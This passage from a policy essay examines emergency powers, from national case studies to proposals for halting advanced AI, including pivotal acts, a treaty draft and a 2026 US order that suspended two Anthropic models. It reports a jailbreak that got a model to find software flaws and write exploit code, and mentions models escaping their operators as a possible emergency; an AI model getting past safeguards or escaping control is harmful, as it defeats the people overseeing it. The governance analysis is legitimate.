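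The study found more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, which is awkward for anyone who wants more people to approve an emergency. One possible reason is that stricter requirements give a government more ways to break the law. A president who faces a hostile upper house may skip the vote, which counts as a breach, while a president who needs nobody's approval can do the same things lawfully. If so, the country with more breaches may still protect its citizens better, because they can at least point to the missing vote.

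### The pandemic reversed the pattern

At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher where the rule of law was stronger and where emergency provisions were more permissive.

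Detection may explain part of this. In a country with independent courts and a free press, somebody is likely to discover that a lockdown order had no legal basis, and a judge may say so in a published ruling, while the same order in an autocracy might never reach a court. Democracies also use emergency powers less often, so many of their officials were applying the rules for the first time.

Neither explanation accounts for the finding that governments with wide emergency powers broke the rules more often. Such governments have less need to break the rules, so they should do so less often. The finding counts against the idea that breaches mainly reflect demanding rules. Perhaps officials who receive very wide powers stop checking the limits of those powers.

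### Misuse after natural disasters

In 1930, soon after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane struck the country. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether other governments also misuse emergency powers after disasters. Natural disasters are useful for this because governments cannot cause them, whereas they can provoke riots.

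They scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on how much power the executive then gains, counting powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the press. They then compared disasters from 1990 to 2011 in up to 122 countries, leaving out any that affected fewer than one person in a thousand. They allowed for how many people each one affected, and for other differences such as national income and the form of government.

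Disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. In larger disasters, governments with more emergency power also had worse records on basic protections such as freedom from torture. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use disasters for purposes other than saving lives.

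The results were much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which is a problem for this conclusion. If misuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, the effect should be stronger where those powers were in force. The researchers point out that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, so a real difference could be hidden. But countries with sweeping emergency clauses may also tend to have worse governments in general, which handle disasters badly with or without special powers.

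The evidence better supports the weaker claim that extra powers did not visibly save lives. This matters for writers like Rossiter, who accepted the dangers of emergency power because he thought it worked. But the evidence comes from floods and earthquakes, and Rossiter was thinking mainly of wars and rebellions. A power to suspend rights may be more useful against an army than against a flood.

### How quickly rights come back

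An emergency can end on schedule and still leave people with fewer rights. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) therefore measured how long countries took to restore the earlier quality of their institutions and protection of civil liberties. Across 850 emergencies, a fair share of countries recovered very quickly, while others recovered very slowly or may never have recovered.

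Countries took longer to return to normal rule when their constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency. This could be because a ruler who gains more power has more reason to keep it, or because there is more to undo. Either explanation would be a reason for constitutions to grant less emergency power. But a stricter clause might change very little if the cause is something else, such as a long tradition of strong presidents who both write generous emergency clauses and dislike giving up power.

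The fast returns outside the United States give some support to Posner and Vermeule's doubts about the ratchet. But a fast return is not always good news, because a country whose citizens had few liberties to begin with had little to lose and can easily get back to its earlier level.

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount that he used it to detain thousands of people without trial and dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. He also had the constitution changed to give the president more power, and that change would remain even if the prisoners were released and the employees rehired.

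In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The added risk depends on the starting risk. If a democracy normally had a 4 percent chance of declining in a given year, its chance would be 7 percent during an emergency, and most democracies would still get through the year without declining. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the emergency from that of the crisis behind it, because an insurrection may weaken a democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency.

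### Routine renewal in Israel and El Salvador

Israel's state of emergency dates from 1948. The Knesset can renew it for a year at a time, according to Johnson, and the government's emergency regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them. Renewal has become routine even though these limits are fairly strict on paper, and governments have used emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security. The Supreme Court has limited how governments use the regulations, but the emergency has continued.

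A legislator who wants to end the emergency has to decide what to do about all the measures that would lapse with it, so voting for another year is easier than if the only question were whether the country was in danger. The Knesset could end the renewals by passing the measures it wants to keep as ordinary laws and then letting the emergency lapse, but the powers in those measures would remain.

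El Salvador's emergency is still in force, and the legislature renews it every month. Legislators first approved it on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed more than 80 people in a surge of murders. According to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026), they have approved the 57th extension, which runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports that the authorities had made more than 93,000 arrests by September.

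The government has a serious argument for continuing. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) reports 1,351 days without a homicide under President Nayib Bukele. But the stated purpose of the emergency has changed. In 2022 it was a response to a wave of killings, which could end visibly. The October 2026 extension was meant to preserve the security already achieved. That task has no end, because either good or bad results would be a reason to continue.

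More frequent votes have not ended the emergency, because Bukele's party dominates the legislature. The October extension passed with 57 votes in a chamber of 60. Even Ackerman's highest threshold, 80 percent, would have required only 48 votes, so the chamber's small minority could not have blocked the extension. The emergency may also continue partly because voters like its results.

### France and the move into ordinary law

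President François Hollande declared a state of emergency in France in 2015 under a 1955 statute. It ended in 2017, but by then parliament had made several of its powers permanent. These included powers over movement and places of worship, and the power to set up security perimeters where police can control who enters.

Johnson thinks this emergency ended "in form rather than substance", though anyone who only counts emergencies would record it as a success. It had an end date, legislators voted on each extension, and it was over after about two years.

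That is a little too strong, since parliament kept only some of the powers, and Posner and Vermeule would add that it may have kept them because they worked. But the measures no longer come up for renewal. During the emergency, the government had to explain to parliament every few months why it still needed them. Now their opponents have to find a majority for repeal, and the people most affected are few. Johnson notes that the measures fell disproportionately on Muslims.

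The courts were a weaker safeguard than they appeared. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, said judges should examine such measures with the strictest scrutiny. But Johnson cites an analysis of court decisions that found judges frequently applied a lower standard to nearly half of the measures.

### American emergencies that nobody ends

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency declared by the US president lapses after a year unless the president renews it. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that, as a check on the president, the act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a vote that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that votes of this kind were unconstitutional. To end an emergency, Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the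 veto takes two-thirds of each house.

In the United States, a president who wants to continue an emergency can do so with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, even if the other 66 and the whole House of Representatives want it to end. This is almost the reverse of Ackerman's plan, under which 21 legislators out of 100 could eventually end an emergency.

The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property while Iranians were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025), and President Trump did so again in November 2025. In September 2026 he also renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026).

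Many American national emergencies have ended. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, lists 33 emergencies declared up to 14 September 2001. Presidents ended 22 of these by order, sometimes because a newer emergency covered the same issue. Nine are still in force. No president seems to have either ended or renewed another, declared in April 1980.

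Automatic expiry has ended only one of the 33. That emergency protected Russian government property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and it lapsed in 2013, a year after the president had declared a new emergency with the same practical effect. Another emergency, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and then continued as before.

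The number of US national emergencies in force has risen. Congress's research service counted 30 in February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2021) put the number at 38 two years later, and Little gives around 40 for January 2025. Surf Wiki's *List of national emergencies in the United States* gives a later figure of 51, but it also reports that presidents had declared 90 emergencies and that 42 had expired, which would leave 48. In August 2026 the president declared another, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The number in late 2026 is therefore probably about 50.

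Most of these emergencies only support sanctions, so Diamond worries more about the others. He counts nearly 100 statutory powers that a president can use just by declaring an emergency. In January 2025 President Trump declared an emergency because, he said, the country was producing too little energy. Diamond says federal agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking new wind farms.

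Courts have been reluctant to ask whether an emergency is real, but more willing to ask whether a statute permits what the president did. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs the president had imposed under an emergency law. Weimar German courts made a similar distinction. This approach gives some protection against a president who claims a power Congress never granted, but none against one who uses a granted power when there is no emergency.

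### What the comparisons leave open

Countries choose their own emergency rules, which makes it hard to tell what effect the rules have. A country with a history of coups may give its president sweeping powers because of that history, and it may also recover slowly from emergencies because coups keep happening. Researchers would then find a correlation between strong powers and slow recovery even if neither caused the other. In their work on disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt address part of this problem by checking whether countries with more disasters had written more generous emergency clauses. They found almost no connection, but this does not rule out other differences between countries, such as how honest their officials are.

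A count of declared emergencies also misses governments that use similar powers without declaring one. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that some governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency during the pandemic. A country with very strict constitutional emergency rules might therefore have few declarations and a good record while its president governs by decree. Their book also doesn't cover statutes, so it can't show whether the statutory powers common in established democracies are safer.

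A return to earlier levels of rights does not necessarily mean that a ruler has given up power. Civil liberties can recover while the same president stays in office with a friendlier court and a larger security service, or because somebody overthrew him.

The most important limit of this evidence is that few governments in these cases controlled all the force that could have removed them. If a government hands back its powers while somebody else could take them away, that is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could. Many of these governments had to face voters within a few years. Others depended on generals who might refuse an order, or on foreign governments that supplied their money and weapons. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that even governments that took power in a military coup are subject to constitutional constraints, but coup leaders also have good reason to be careful,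 since other officers have just seen a coup succeed.

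## Would an actor that halts AI restore an order or found one?

Most of the governments that gave up emergency power could have lost it anyway, to voters, generals or foreign allies. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have imagined an actor that nobody could remove. It would enforce a *halt* to the development of more capable AI against companies and countries that wanted to continue. Supporters of a halt fear superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking. Nobody knows a reliable way to make such a system do what its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment.

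A company needs no emergency power to stop its own work. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that those companies could in theory slow work on their own models at any time. An actor that stopped everyone else would be deciding for people who never agreed. It might suspend AI development to protect the existing order and then step back, or it might have to create a new order before it could safely step back.

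### The pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for the most drastic kind of halt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in every kind of intellectual work.

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that they could not do so with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because no one would survive the first serious failure. They also have limited time. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are widespread, and researchers keep publishing better methods, so increasingly weak groups become able to build dangerous systems. He roughly estimates that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too.

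A careful group cannot solve this by building only weak, harmless systems, since a less careful group will later build a strong one. Yudkowsky thinks that restraint by all the major powers would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in chips and software stopped completely everywhere. He concludes that somebody must use an aligned AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. He gives "burn all GPUs" as an example to show roughly how much power this would take, not as a recommendation. Any AI with that much power would be dangerous, so he thinks there are no weak and safe pivotal acts.

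The two-year figure is a guess, and many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction closer to 10 percent than to certainty. Yudkowsky himself allows that a worldwide stop to progress in chips and software could be an alternative to a pivotal act, and his institute has since drafted a treaty to bring one about. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and research into better methods. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

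Burning all GPUs once would not be enough, because factories could make more. The actor would have to keep finding and destroying new ones, which would require a standing power to inspect and forbid.

### Critch's process of many hands

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project probably will cause it if the world lets them all run. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first careful laboratory should therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that long before the laboratory could do that, it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

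Critch also thinks the plan would do harm before anyone carried it out. The laboratory would have to hire people who were willing to attack other companies, and these people might come to distrust each other. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their safety and race to build a powerful system first. Once the laboratory had such a system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Critch wants humanity to have emergency tools for disabling hardware, but he does not want AI laboratories to plan them.

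In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes that many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that could physically disable computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. One group might design the devices, another build them, and governments install them in their own territory.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run these devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Dividing up the construction of the devices does not settle who gives the order to fire them, and if one office gives it, the network is about as coercive as burning GPUs. But one advantage of Critch's process is that the participants could refuse. A government with the devices on its own soil could disconnect them, much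 as the Roman tribunes could obstruct a dictator because they had stayed in office.

Critch's hope that evidence would persuade outsiders has partly come true, though a working process is still far off. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI, in case they were needed.

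### Soares on acting without deciding the future

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks a small group may have to act anyway. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he sees none, and he doubts a committee would do the job well. In that case, he thinks the duty falls on whoever can prevent the catastrophe.

Soares does not think this entitles the group to shape the future as it likes. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their moral views for all time, and that fixing today's views would be one too. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger, avoid any other lasting decision, and leave the larger questions to some process that lets people's values keep developing.

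He is hopeful partly because he expects people who can solve alignment to be sensible enough to see why they should not keep control. Their good sense is a weak safeguard. Roman dictators gave up their power while surrounded by other magistrates and citizen soldiers, and Machiavelli thought absolute authority could corrupt a people very quickly.

Even a group with perfect intentions would have to choose the process for deciding the future. A vote of all the world's adults, a conference of governments and a panel of philosophers would each give that decision to different people, so choosing among them is already a large decision about the future. The revolutionary party Schmitt described, which promised to rule only until the people could freely express their will, had the same difficulty.

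### Who commissions each actor

Schmitt's five questions about a ruler's authority, methods and end have different answers for a laboratory, a state and a treaty body. The table's last column is based on the MIRI draft.

| | Laboratory acting alone | One state acting abroad | Body under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | None | Its own legislature, but nobody in the target country | The states that signed |
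| Existing constitutions | Remain, but may be unable to control it | Remain, though it overrides the target's laws | Remain |
| Lasting rules | Yes, if it keeps enforcing the halt | Only if it keeps coming back | Yes |
| Ending event | It believes that AI has become safe | The target gives up or loses its hardware | Safety methods and controls that do not exist yet |
| Judge of that event | The laboratory | Mainly the state itself | The United States and China |

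Nobody has the authority to commission the laboratory. A commissarial dictator receives his task from people who hold office under a constitution that also covers those he will command. There is no world constitution, and a company's board cannot authorise the laboratory to destroy chips in other countries. The laboratory would therefore lack a mandate and fail the commissarial definition, however modest its aims, even if it dissolved itself the day after destroying every GPU.

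This would make the laboratory a sovereign dictator only if it also claimed that humanity had authorised it to make a new order, as the Convention claimed to act for the French people. A laboratory that pleads only necessity is more like Locke's man who pulls down his neighbour's house to stop a fire, and whom the neighbour can sue afterwards. If the authorities can likewise arrest the laboratory's staff, they can also take over its AI, and the halt lasts only as long as they want it to. If they cannot arrest the staff, nobody can hold the laboratory to account.

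A state that sabotages a foreign data center may have a valid commission at home, where its legislature can authorise, limit and defund the operation. But in Bodin's terms, a legislature can lend only power that it owns, and it owns no power over foreigners.

The MIRI draft tries to fill this gap by having its members agree in advance that any of them may take "protective actions" against a project that seems to be aiming at superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The acting state must say publicly what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. Between members, this arrangement is close to a commissarial mandate.

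The draft allows the same actions against countries that never joined, based on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack. Acting against a data center because it might produce superintelligence means responding to a forecast, which gives the defender much less guidance about how much force is enough than an actual attack would. A council of the United States and China would review each action, but its decisions need both countries' consent, so either could probably block a finding against itself.

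The treaty body has the best claim to be commissarial. Governments would create it through their ordinary power to make treaties, and their constitutions would stay in force. In an urgent case, its director could tighten the limits on AI immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

However, the council could also amend the treaty, and amendments would take effect for every member as soon as the council's members agreed. At first, two countries could therefore rewrite the rules for all the others. A state that objected could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips when it left, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. The draft would create a mostly commissarial body with a small constituent power inside it, the reverse of the Convention, where Schmitt found commissarial agents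 working inside a sovereign dictatorship.

### Why a halt tends towards founding

Once the Aequi had gone home, Cincinnatus had nothing left to do. The Aequi could return only by raising another army. After a halt to AI, the knowledge of how to build it would remain in published papers and in the heads of thousands of engineers. If the enforcer stopped enforcing the halt, development would resume and bring back the danger.

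The danger might be closer than before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Their draft lets people own up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip, without monitoring. At that rate, a system that needs 16 of these chips today would need less than one after three years. An enforcer that controlled only large data centers would have to watch smaller and smaller ones, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research, and it suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring their workplaces to check compliance.

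For these reasons a halt can't end with a return to the situation before it, because that situation produced the danger. It can end safely only when something new exists. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
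- a globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. If nobody can meet the conditions, the controls become permanent. Either way, people would live under institutions that did not exist before the halt. Schmitt's fourth question is what event ends the rule, and by that measure a halt counts as founding an order rather than restoring one.

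According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He argues that a ban lasting until there is such proof would require an official institution to build superintelligence, and that governments, which already have armies and police, would control the result. He calls this the worst way he can think of to do so.

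Yudkowsky lends some support to Ball's premise, since he expects many alignment problems to show up only in systems that are already dangerous. But Ball sets a high standard. Regulators often approve things on good evidence short of proof, and some of that evidence could come from weaker systems. Ball's concern about the institution is better supported, because the globally monitored project on the MIRI list looks a lot like the one he fears.

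An actor can found something new without founding a tyranny, or even a government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It created lasting rules and inspections, but countries kept their own constitutions. A permanent rule about one technology is much narrower in scope than the new constitution the Convention was supposed to make.

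### The case that a halt restores

Supporters of a halt can point out that it would leave almost every institution untouched. Courts would still sit and elections would go ahead. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI, and the treaty body could make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. The research ban would directly affect perhaps tens of thousands of people. A halt would suspend less of the constitution than many ordinary states of emergency do.

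This reply works much better for a treaty body than for a laboratory. Inspectors who count chips cannot easily use the same power to close a parliament. An AI that could find and destroy every GPU could probably be used to do so, and Yudkowsky himself argues that abilities of this kind carry over to other tasks. The AI's owners might leave every institution alone, but the people running those institutions would know that they survived by the owners' choice.

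The treaty would also need surveillance that a government could misuse. Scher and colleagues concede this, but answer that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This is a good answer only for readers who think superintelligence is close.

A halt also gives society more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would let society prepare for it and solve more of the problems it raises. On this view, the enforcer decides only that nobody may make an irreversible choice yet. The enforcer then resembles Rousseau's dictator, who can temporarily suspend the laws but cannot make new ones.

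But sick people may die during a halt before better AI can find a cure, and the countries that lead when it begins may keep their lead. The extra time helps everyone decide only if the enforcer does not also choose who decides. The MIRI draft would reserve the larger groups of AI chips for its members and give the two leading powers the final word.

The last and most serious reply is that uncontrolled AI might destroy the order a commissarial dictator is supposed to save. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, warns that such AI would strip all states of their sovereignty and could extinguish humanity. If so, leaving AI alone would not preserve the present order, and a halt would be closer to Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus than to the Convention's rule.

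A real danger is a strong reason for somebody to act, but it doesn't show who has the authority. Every actor in the table could cite the danger, and so could one that was mistaken or lying. The Romans could confirm that the Aequi had surrounded an army by talking to the horsemen who escaped, but most citizens cannot check a laboratory's claim that a rival is months away from catastrophe. The danger also doesn't determine when the halt should end, because it justifies the thirtieth year of a halt as well as the first.

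### A crisis that lasts for decades

Rousseau could forbid any extension of a dictatorship because he assumed the crisis would be short. Scher and colleagues expect a long one. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

After a thirty-year halt, restoring the previous order would mean reconstructing something that few people remembered. Most of the officials enforcing the halt would never have worked under the earlier rules, and voters under forty-eight would have been too young to have a say in starting it. The old AI industry would be gone, along with many of the people who knew how it worked.

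A long danger also removes the usual excuse for emergency power, that there is no time to legislate. A parliament that expects a danger to last until 2056 has time to hold hearings, pass a law, see how it works and amend it. A halt that began as an emergency measure should therefore become ordinary law within a few years or end. Passing it as ordinary law would make it more legitimate but also harder to reverse, as the French measures of 2017 were.

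Scher and colleagues argue that it is safer to prepare for a long halt, since leaders can always decide later that a shorter one is acceptable, and this makes continuation the default. Under their draft, permanently relaxing the limits would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place by refusing. A single government could therefore prolong the emergency, whereas Ackerman wanted a minority to be able to end one.

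### A temporary pause or a permanent ban

Proposals to stop AI development differ in what would end the stop. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Six months was a minimum, so the letter set no end date. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that the pause was better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

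Most newer proposals would end the halt when a specified event occurs. A 2025 statement publicised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

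In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause and a ban in the same bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for violators. Sanders's office described the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary in a press release.

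| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training above the level of GPT-4 | No set event, but not before six months |
| Public statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | An amendment by the council |
| Data center bill, 2026 | New data centers | A law that protects the public |
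| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Advanced AI development | A working agency with rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Superintelligence | Only repeal |

None of these sets a date on which the stop would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

The Sanders–Casar pause is the more commissarial half of the bill. Congress would order it under the existing constitution, and it would be fairly easy to tell when it ended, because the agency would have to publish rules. But the agency would control the timing. The Decemvirs stayed in office by holding back two tables of laws, and an agency that liked the pause could similarly prolong it by finding more problems with its draft. A president who disliked the pause could push the agency to publish thin rules within weeks. Even if the pause ended on time, development would resume under a new regulator, so the earlier situation would be only partly restored.

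The ban is different because it has no planned end. It would be an ordinary change in the law, which Congress could repeal, and its sponsors do not have to explain how they would restore anything. An open-ended ban suits a danger that lasts as long as people know how to build the technology, but it also means that supporters would never have to return to Congress to show that the ban was still needed.

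A permanent ban depends heavily on its definitions, because a bad one will not expire. The bill's summary defines superintelligence as any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Read broadly, this definition might cover systems already in use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction.

Neither half of the bill would bind other countries. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. If another government refused to stop, Congress could keep the ban at home while others went ahead, or authorise force against a country whose citizens had never voted for it.

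## Which limits could hold an actor that halts AI

A government's emergency order has already taken advanced AI offline, though only two models and only for a few weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. The order was a much smaller measure than a halt, because Anthropic and everyone else could still develop better models. But it shows how a powerful government may behave when it acts against AI in a hurry.

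### Eighteen days in June

The order followed a report from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours in which Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

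The government did not publish its reasons. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's side from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and he presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

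Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the order removed a product but reduced the danger very little. Anthropic had a stake in the result of its tests, but the government gave the public no evidence to check it against.

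The legal authority was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model.

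Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, but he objected that the government had acted on contested facts, without any standards, against a company it was already fighting in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. He argued that Congress has to set the standards and the process if Washington wants to switch leading models on and off. His objection holds even if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, because an official with a grudge could have sent the same letter as one with good evidence.

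Nobody outside the negotiations knew what would end the restrictions. The Commerce Department decided both that the danger was serious enough to act on and when to stop. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, criticizes the two sides for settling the matter in private letters and publishing no standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much wider aim than fixing a jailbreak.

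The restrictions ended, but companies now had a reason to ask the government before releasing a model. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and by 8 July it had the government's approval for a broad launch. Lee (2026) published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* within three weeks of the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case at length. It notes that an executive order of 2 June expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement, and that in August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for new models but declined to publish it.

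"Licensing in practice" seems to fairly describe how the leading companies now behave. It is weaker than licensing by law, since a company could release a model without asking and argue about it in court. But a licensing law would set public criteria, and Congress could repeal it. Opponents of the French emergency measures made permanent in 2017 could at least read them in the statute book.

### What legislators have proposed

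In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he called for laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as the bill he introduced in September would do. He was asking Congress to legislate, and even a permanent ban needs no emergency power if it is passed as an ordinary law. But that law would bind only the United States, and Sanders wrote in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem".

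California has asked for something closer to emergency power. Its recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike the June order, such a cap would restrict development itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals do not define what would count as an emergency.

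The missing definition matters because of Frazier's warning, in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Ackerman avoided this danger by requiring an actual attack before anyone could declare an emergency. Supporters of a halt can't accept that rule, because they think the first real disaster might leave nobody to respond to it.

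They can accept part of Frazier's argument. A legislature has time to pass an ordinary law about a danger that is only forecast, however worrying the forecast. Emergency power is easier to justify for events that have already begun, such as a model that has escaped its operators or a secret training run that inspectors have just found. With this division, most of a halt could rest on ordinary law, and officials would have less room to declare emergencies based on predictions.

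Rasser has drafted limits for this narrower kind of power. Under his plan, a new US agency could review an acute threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to check the claim before the agency published a written finding, which would be due within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. For lesser dangers, the agency could require a patch or restrict a model to certain customers.

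These deadlines might not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The quick check of Amazon's claim, the milder remedies and the written reasons would have helped more. Maldonado adds that a government can switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded, and it can do little about models in other countries.

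### Rossiter's criteria for a worldwide halt

Rossiter devised his criteria for constitutional dictatorship for a single state with a legislature, courts and voters. An actor that halted AI everywhere would have to meet them without a world government to apply them.

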